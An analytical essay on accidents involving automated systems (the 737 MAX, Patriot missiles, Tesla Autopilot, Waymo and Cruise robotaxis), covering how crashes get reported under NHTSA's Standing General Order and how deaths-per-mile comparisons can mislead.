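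Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended MCAS activation and correct it at once, and it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from these assumptions, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Investigators knew about these flights because of the crashes, so the flights cannot show what proportion of crews would have coped. They do show that the simulator test omitted the simultaneous alerts that all three crews faced. The House Transportation Committee's final report also describes an earlier warning about slow reactions, a 10-second MCAS scenario that Boeing's test pilot considered catastrophic.

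### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence missile system. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever its computer classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within about ten days, killing three airmen.

In the earlier accident, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Britain's defence ministry blamed the inexperience of the American troops and a failure of the "identification friend or foe" system, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio query, according to The Register (2004).

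*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the shootdowns, describes what happened next. Commanders wanted another check before anything fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, a radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later traced to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

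The standby rule did not cause this accident, since in automatic mode a ready launcher would presumably have fired at the false target anyway. But the rule failed to serve its only purpose, because it created a pause for someone to reconsider without ensuring that the person giving the order knew what would end the pause.

The two shootdowns involved different errors. In one, the computer mistook a real aircraft for a missile, and in the other it detected a missile where there was nothing. Soon after the shootdowns, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* argued that a broken transponder, the device that answers the identification query, might explain one incident but was unlikely to explain three. This argument holds only if all three incidents are of the same kind. The U.S. Army lists just two shootdowns by Patriots, and in the third incident an American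 F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

The shootdowns had in common the way people used the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

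Training exercises had also exposed part of the problem. The Board wrote that the identification system had performed very poorly in many of them, as it later did in Iraq, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The evidence for this weakness is stronger than the evidence that it contributed to the deaths. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed, and a problem with aircraft identification signals does not obviously explain why a system would detect a ballistic missile that did not exist.

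The Board also gave a reason not to infer too much from two shootdowns. With about 60 batteries and so many flights, it reckoned that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could produce a few deaths. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Hawley instead counts them as two of the 11 times that Patriots fired at supposed missiles. A pilot deciding whether to fly near a battery needs something like the rate per flight, while an officer deciding whether to trust the system when it identifies a target as a missile needs Hawley's rate.

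The lack of a third shootdown is poor evidence that the Army had solved the problem, because after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the war. Tests are more informative because they kept exposing crews to difficult cases. Hawley writes that the Army changed its training and added more oversight of firing decisions, yet the same sort of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

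### Tesla's Autopilot and crossing trucks

The 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, closely resembled one in Delray Beach, Florida, nearly three years later. In each, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged passed under a trailer, and the driver died. The details below come from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (completed in January 2020).

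| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Time | 4:36 pm, in daylight | 6:17 am, just before twilight |
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65 mph) | 69 mph (55 mph) |
| Truck's movement | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing the car's lanes to turn left |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | None |
| Driver's reaction | None | None |

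After Williston, Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the white side of the trailer from a brightly lit sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar ignores anything that looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid braking unnecessarily. In the IEEE Spectrum article *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect*, Ackerman wrote that with autonomous cars, "each kind of accident only has to happen once". He thought a similar crash could well happen again, but that a software fix would put an end to such crashes.

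The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gave a different explanation in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The automatic braking was built to prevent rear-end collisions, and the camera system recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of the backs of vehicles. When investigators tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a realistic artificial vehicle crossing in front of it. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed its braking for crossing traffic. Because the system had worked as designed, NHTSA found no defect.

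If a bright sky was the problem, a similar crash should not happen in the dark, but it could happen in any light if the system could not reliably handle crossing vehicles. The Delray Beach crash happened before dawn on an unlit stretch of road, and the trailer had side lights and reflective tape. Tesla told the NTSB that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic. It also said that the camera system had not consistently tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar had not agreed on an object ahead at any point.

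The Delray Beach crash strongly supports NHTSA's explanation. The bright sky may still have contributed at Williston, since the two cars had different cameras and may have failed to detect the trucks for somewhat different reasons. But software that was better at detecting white trailers against the sky would not have helped the driver at Delray Beach.

In September 2016, Tesla had also changed the timing of Autopilot's warnings to drivers whose hands were off the wheel, and had begun locking drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they failed to respond. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile.

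So the new warnings did not malfunction at Delray Beach. They were meant for drivers who stopped paying attention for much longer. This limit was foreseeable, because NHTSA had already noted in 2017 that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds.

The NTSB's main remedies were still untried. After Williston, it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to stop drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for, and to better detect whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to check that manufacturers restricted the systems in this way, but NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so. By the time of the Delray Beach report, Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not formally responded. Its owner's manual said Autopilot was for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on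 US 441, which had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash site.

Tesla had told the NTSB during another investigation that Autopilot was safe on such roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. The NTSB agreed that an attentive driver would have seen the truck at Delray Beach in time to avoid it. They disagreed about whether a manufacturer can count on that attention. The Delray Beach crash shows that the hazard the NTSB described after Williston was still present. Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, so the crash cannot show whether doing so would save lives.

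### Telling a repeat from a coincidence

Trucks often pull out in front of cars, and some of those cars will be Teslas on Autopilot. Two similar deaths could therefore happen by coincidence, even if Autopilot contributed to neither. Investigators can establish from two crashes whether the same weakness contributed to both, but they would need crash rates to tell whether drivers using Autopilot hit crossing trucks more often than other drivers.

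Two crashes can look strikingly alike for reasons unrelated to the automated system. In both Florida crashes the trailer sheared off the car's roof because of the trailer's height. Ackerman cites an analysis of fatal crashes between cars and large trucks, which found that the car went underneath in 88 per cent of those involving the truck's side. The useful resemblance is that neither car braked for a truck crossing in plain view, especially since NHTSA had produced the same failure on a test track.

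The Airbus A320 provides a clearer series. Its pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, and sometimes they had the wrong one selected. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists three cases:

- At Gatwick in 1988, a crew that had planned a three-degree descent was in vertical speed mode by mistake, and almost landed three miles short of the runway.
- At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error, but only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude.
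- At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew appears to have selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

These are hard to dismiss as coincidence, because the error is so specific and the wrong setting has the same leading digits as the intended one at both San Diego and Strasbourg. Gawron also lists a fatal A320 crash at Bangalore in 1990, in which the crew misused a different descent mode. A display that made angles and vertical speeds easier to tell apart might not have helped at Bangalore, even though "confusion over descent modes" could describe all four.

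This suggests treating two accidents as the same kind if the same remedy would probably have prevented both. Whether they match then depends on the remedy being considered. Better recognition of anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, so the two shootdowns are separate problems for an engineer working on that software, but a repeat for someone deciding how much control to give the operators. The NTSB likewise compared the 737 MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when blocked airspeed probes set off a series of messages that the crew could not make sense of. Correcting MCAS would not have helped that aircraft, but clearer guidance on which alert to deal with first might have helped in all three accidents.

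### Judging resemblance in hindsight

One objection is that people choose what counts as "the same kind" of accident after seeing both accidents. This has some force, because any two accidents will have something in common. If an investigator compares two crashes on 20 features, and each has a one-in-five chance of matching by luck, about four will match even if the crashes are unrelated. The investigator can then easily define the kind of accident by those four.

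The best protection against tailoring a description to fit a later accident is to use one written before that accident happened. The FAA's directive of November 2018 linked a false sensor reading to repeated nose-down trim four months before the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB adopted its Williston report in September 2017, about a year and a half before Delray Beach. A 2011 industry study, which NHTSA quoted, had found that automatic braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles.

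For the Patriot, the corresponding document is a paper Hawley drafted in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. This is weaker evidence than the FAA directive or the NTSB report, because Hawley is judging his own forecast, the 1992 version was unpublished, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005, after the shootdowns.

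Hindsight can also distort judgements about the people involved. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not called off the missile once it was in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board could look for warning signs already knowing that the target was false, but the officer had to interpret them while the missile was in the air.

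Even warnings written in advance call for some caution, because people remember the ones that came true. A fair test of an expert's foresight would also count the warnings that no accident followed. Hawley's claim is easier to believe because it is limited. He says that specialists in human error are very good at predicting what kinds of mistake a system will lead to, but very weak at predicting when or how often those mistakes will happen.

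## Which accidents reach the record, and who controls the data

Measuring how often a system's mistakes end in a crash requires a count of crashes. For automated cars on American roads, the main count comes from the companies that make or run the cars. NHTSA has required them to report crashes since June 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

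Before a researcher can read about a crash, the company must learn that it happened and establish whether its system was on. The crash must also be serious enough to report, and the company may then black out parts of the report before NHTSA publishes it. Crashes drop out or lose detail at each stage, for reasons that differ from one company to the next.

### What companies must report

The order applied to 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the crash had certain consequences:

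| Most serious consequence | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if no other vehicle was involved or the car struck something |

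NHTSA defines the key terms broadly. A system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not activate. An injury or airbag deployment counts if it happens in any vehicle in the crash. A car can be "involved" without touching anything if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision. The five-day reporting period begins when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

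Until 2025, a tow-away was enough to require a report for crashes involving driver assistance too. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but criticised NHTSA for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that under-report. In May 2026, after public comment, NHTSA kept the 2025 rules unchanged and said it planned to make them permanent regulations. A month later it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

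NHTSA also rejected requests to collect each fleet's mileage. It said the order was designed to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate must therefore get the mileage from another source.

### How a company learns of a crash

Some carmakers receive an automatic message from the car after a crash, while others learn of it only when a customer, a police officer or a lawyer contacts them. The crash must be violent enough to trigger the message, and the car needs a mobile signal and a working antenna to send it. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's records of severe crashes mostly depend on an airbag or another single-use safety device going off. Airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police reported in 2021, and a car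 can hit and kill a pedestrian without setting one off.

Differences in detection can make equally safe systems look very different. Suppose two makers' systems both crash 10 times per million miles, and each drives 10 million miles. Each then has 100 crashes. If one maker detects 90 per cent of its crashes and the other detects 30 per cent, their reports will show this:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
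| True crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 30 |
| Apparent crashes per million miles | 9 | 3 |

Maker A's system appears three times as dangerous as Maker B's. If Maker A improved its software and halved its crashes, it would still report 45 crashes to Maker B's 30, even though its system would be safer than Maker B's.

Anyone who knew the two detection rates could correct for them by dividing the 90 reports by 0.9 and the 30 by 0.3, but outsiders seldom know the rates. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. That helps with serious crashes, but NHTSA cannot find a crash this way if the maker's equipment missed it and police recorded it as ordinary because nobody told them the system was on.

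Tesla has filed about 85 per cent of all driver-assistance crash reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Lambert thinks Tesla's customers drive more miles with such systems than any other maker's, so a large share need not mean a more dangerous product. Tesla's automatic crash messages probably raise its share further. Without mileage and detection rates for every maker, nobody can say how much each cause contributes to the 85 per cent.

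Under-reporting also affects the human benchmark. In explaining its safety statistics, Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate looks nine times as high. Jacobs also estimates that human drivers have one crash per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included, which makes the robotaxis' rate less than four times as high.

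### Why deaths are attractive as data

Fatal crashes are much harder to miss. Police investigate nearly all of them, and NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System aims to record every one on U.S. public roads. If one of each maker's 100 crashes in the example had killed someone, both deaths would almost certainly have entered the federal record, even though one maker had missed 70 of its crashes. But a researcher would then have only one event per system to study instead of 100.

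Federal records may include nearly every death without reliably showing which ones happened while an automated system was driving. They rely heavily on police reports, and an officer at the scene usually has only the driver's account of whether the system was on, or no account if the driver died. The best evidence is in the car's own data, which the manufacturer is often best placed to retrieve and interpret. Researchers may therefore depend on the manufacturer for the information they need to choose which deaths to compare.

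### Was the system driving?

Companies and regulators also disagree about how recently a system must have been on for a crash to count. NHTSA uses 30 seconds. In 2026 it defended this window by saying that handing control between car and driver takes time, and that drivers may be confused about whether they or the car is in control. It added that changing the window would make trends hard to compare with earlier years.

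Tesla uses five seconds in its own statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its more advanced driver-assistance product, which is still Level 2 despite the name. Koopman quotes the company's reason, that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* shows that Tesla applied the same limit to Autopilot and described it as a way to keep the figures conservative.

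At 70 mph, a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds and nearly six-tenths of a mile in 30. A driver might become uneasy about the system, switch it off 12 seconds before a bend, and then misjudge the bend. If the crash was serious enough, Tesla would have to report it to NHTSA as one with the system engaged, because the system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla's own statistics would count it as manual driving, because the system had been off for more than five seconds. That would improve the system's record and worsen the manual record Tesla compares it with.

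The longer window can include crashes unrelated to the system. If a driver switches off the system, drives normally for 20 seconds and then crashes after running a red light, the crash will appear in NHTSA's data. This suits a regulator that would rather look at some irrelevant crashes than miss a defect. Five seconds is defensible for a crash rate, but Tesla could show whether the choice matters by publishing the counts for 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

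The 30-second rule is also easy to misread. It requires only that the system was active at some moment in the 30 seconds before the crash, but UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* (2026) opens by stating that a Tesla's driver assistance had been active "for 30 seconds" before a collision. Some companies have also filed driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse, and NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this.

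Accounts of whether an automated system was driving can change quickly, as they did after a fatal crash in Texas in June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, who was inside. Local authorities first reported that the car's automated driving assistance had been engaged. The NTSB's preliminary investigation then found that the driver, Michael Butler, had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed.

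Both accounts are partly true. Butler said he switched on FSD while changing the music and then passed out. If the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, the crash belongs in NHTSA's data as an engaged crash, even though Butler's foot was controlling the speed. A researcher counting deaths by engagement status alone would group it with Delray Beach, where Autopilot steered into the side of a truck and the driver did nothing. The pedal data make Butler's crash poor evidence that FSD itself sped through a residential area. They don't show why Butler pressed the pedal, or whether a car should accept full acceleration there from a driver who may be unconscious. NHTSA is running its own investigation.

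In Dallas that August, a man died on Maple Avenue after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The order requires a report within five days because the Waymo came into contact with a pedestrian in a fatal crash. The death therefore belongs in any complete list of fatal crashes involving automated driving systems, although a human-driven car hit the man first and the Waymo's contribution is hard to determine.

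It would be wrong to remove such deaths from the data automatically. If the man landed against the side of the Waymo with no warning, his death provides almost no evidence about its driving. But if he was in its path for two seconds and it failed to brake, or if it moved after the contact, his death may provide a good deal. Telling these cases apart requires a second-by-second account of what happened.

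### What the public can read

That description belongs in the narrative, a free-text field at the end of the report. A company may ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was within its operating domain. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports and the other two fields in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially no narratives.

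Lambert has tried to work around this by matching the reports with local news. Tesla leaves the city, month, car model, speed and time of the crash visible, with the time given in Coordinated Universal Time. Lambert converts that to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the place, vehicle and outcome agree. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the investigation had added three deadly crashes by November.

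Two of the matches are especially puzzling because each Tesla had stopped in a live freeway lane before another vehicle hit it. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, a Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, on 6 October 2025 when a truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, a pickup hit a stationary Tesla in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 am. Both drivers died. For the Florida crash, Tesla reported the system's status as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero.

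These facts fit at least two explanations. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known perception failure called phantom braking. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, so that the system stopped the car as designed. In that case, the question would be whether stopping in a traffic lane is a safe response. One sentence of narrative could probably show which happened. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, adds that the Dutch authorities' file on approving Tesla's system is sealed too, so researchers can't get the missing detail from Europe.

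Public reports can also arrive late. On 31 May 2026, a Model 3 hit an overturned truck on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, killing two of the Tesla's passengers and a man who had stopped to help the truck driver. Tesla filed the crash as a five-day report, but UA.News reported that it appeared among the September filings, more than three months later. The delay doesn't prove a breach, because the five days run from when Tesla received notice, but a crash that kills three people is hard to overlook. NHTSA had opened an audit of late reporting in August 2025, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*. Tesla blamed earlier delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

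NHTSA receives a complete copy of every report that Tesla redacts and can demand more information, so TechRadar's suggestion that the redactions deprive the authorities of information is wrong in NHTSA's case. In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA worked out how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 crashes, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended that investigation, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. Nobody could have reached either result from the public version of Tesla's filings. The redactions do withhold information from independent researchers, bereaved families and state governments, because NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing the confidential fields with them.

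### The case for confidentiality

Tesla has argued in court that competitors could use the withheld fields to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that a company making such a claim does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It only has to show that it keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA responded by stating in the order that it gives no such assurance for any field except the three. Companies also cite their customers' privacy, although NHTSA removes personal details before publication.

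The commercial argument for confidentiality is strongest for the software version. A rival that could see it on thousands of reports might learn which releases had caused trouble and how fast Tesla was fixing them. Researchers want it for the same reason. The argument is much weaker for the narrative. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for it, but tells them to keep the claims narrow and to bracket the specific words that are confidential. A statement that a driver had stopped responding would be of little use to a rival such as Ford. The four large manufacturers that publish their narratives evidently consider the risk acceptable.

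Secrecy also lets a company choose which crashes to explain. Days after the Texas crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way and reached 73 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings later supported him, and Tesla had good reason to answer a serious accusation. But Tesla has given no comparable explanation in its public reports on the two freeway stops. If companies release data mainly when the data clear them, the public will see a misleading sample even though every statement is true.

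### When the data themselves are in dispute

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla pointed out in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* that the families had first sued and settled with the driver. It also argued that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed, and it would say much the same of Butler in Texas.

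Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this package. Their forensic expert recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the upload had succeeded, and Tesla then found its copy. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding it, but Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily and had not meant to conceal anything. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and awarded damages that would cost it about $243 million.

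The verdict doesn't establish why the data went missing, and an honest failure to search properly would have had the same effect on the evidence. Until the expert recovered the data, the parties argued about the accident without the best record of what the car had detected. Most crashes never lead to a lawsuit that could pay for such work.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise had the relevant video from the beginning, but its first reports to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging.

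A law firm that Cruise hired to review the episode found that staff had tried to show officials the full video without explaining it, but internet problems had interrupted it in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

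The San Francisco crash began like the one in Dallas, with a human driver knocking a pedestrian into a robotaxi. Cruise's first account omitted that the car then misjudged what it had hit and moved when it should have stayed still. Only that omitted part revealed a serious defect, so a researcher relying on the first account could reasonably have set the crash aside as somebody else's fault.

In 2026, some commenters on the order asked NHTSA to require independent verification of companies' reports. The agency declined, saying that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh and that checking them first would cause delay. That is a fair reason to accept an unverified report on the fifth day, but a weaker one for not checking a sample of fatal crashes against the cars' own data months later, when delay would no longer matter.

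## Deaths per mile: small numbers and unlike comparisons

Even if a company reported every death and published its mileage, its death rate could still be misleading. Deaths are so rare that chance can change the rate a lot, and the system may have driven easier or harder miles than people do.

### How luck affects a count of deaths

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that every mile carries the same small risk and that one death makes another neither more nor less likely. If the death rate is λ per mile and a fleet drives n miles, the expected number of deaths is λn, and the probability of exactly k deaths is:

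P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would average three deaths per 275 million miles, but it would have one or none about 20 per cent of the time, and five or more about 18 per cent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was below the human one. At that level of confidence, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The probability of no deaths is e^(−λn), so:

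e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. They did not foresee how quickly a commercial service could accumulate miles. Waymo (2026) reported that its robotaxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

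A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and the required distance then grows. Kalra and Paddock estimate it at about 5 billion miles for cars that are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43, a difference only just larger than chance could produce. A test of that length would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles.

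*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies based such estimates on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the normal curve. They also limited the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures, a condition that 43 deaths meets. But they plotted the same formula for much larger improvements, where it is no longer accurate. For cars that are 90 per cent safer it gives about 31 million miles, although even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. Cars that were 90 per cent safer would have about a three-in-four chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

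Counting ordinary crashes would be much quicker than counting deaths. One member of a mailing list for safety engineers concluded from RAND's graph that comparing crash rates would take only about a million miles. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this would hold only if the cars encountered the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

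### Tesla's 130 million miles

After the 2016 Williston crash, Tesla said the death was the first known in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, while American vehicles in general had one death every 94 million miles. Those figures correspond to 0.77 and 1.06 deaths per 100 million miles. Ackerman took the comparison as evidence that cars with such systems were already much safer than cars without them.

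The exact 95 per cent interval for Autopilot's rate runs from about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Over 130 million miles, a fleet would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of one death or none at the upper rate, and the same chance of any death at the lower rate. Tesla's record was therefore compatible with Autopilot being anywhere from about 50 times safer than ordinary American driving to four times as dangerous. A system as dangerous as ordinary driving would have done at least this well about 60 per cent of the time.

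One more death the following week would have changed the figure from one in 130 million miles to one in about 65 million, which would have made Autopilot look worse than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016) reprinted Tesla's statement with a remark that this was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement".

More miles would have narrowed the interval but not made the comparison fair. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla Crash Will Shape the Future of Automated Cars* called the comparison coarse, because Autopilot was meant only for highways and the national figure covers every kind of road. The national figure also covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, which have about 23 rider deaths per 100 million miles according to Kalra and Paddock. A new luxury saloon should have a lower death rate than the national average even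 without automation.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the company. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but the calculation requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025, according to an incident tracker on the website Humanoid Liability, a car travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was waiting at a red light and could hardly have avoided the crash. The crash still belongs in the count because the human figures also include drivers hit by someone else. The Dallas death happened after June 2026, so it falls outside the period covered by this mileage.

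Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its other figures set an upper limit. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with "serious injury or worse" than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Since the category includes deaths, no more than three of the crashes that Waymo counted can have been fatal. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was parked or nothing touched it, and those for which it could not get the police report, so the limit does not cover them.

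| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.23 to 3.2 |

All three intervals contain the national rate of 1.09, so on RAND's benchmark Waymo has not shown that it causes or suffers fewer deaths. With one fatal crash on its record, it would need about 435 million miles to show that.

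RAND's benchmark is open to dispute because it counts people killed. Driverless Future says RAND should have counted fatal crashes, because a single crash can kill several people. On that site's figures, the distance needed without a death rises slightly, to about 290 million miles. Waymo argues on its data page for counting the vehicles involved. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver.

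Waymo's argument is correct for a small fleet among other traffic, and the choice of unit matters a good deal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes in the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles there, excluding freeways, so their rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure.

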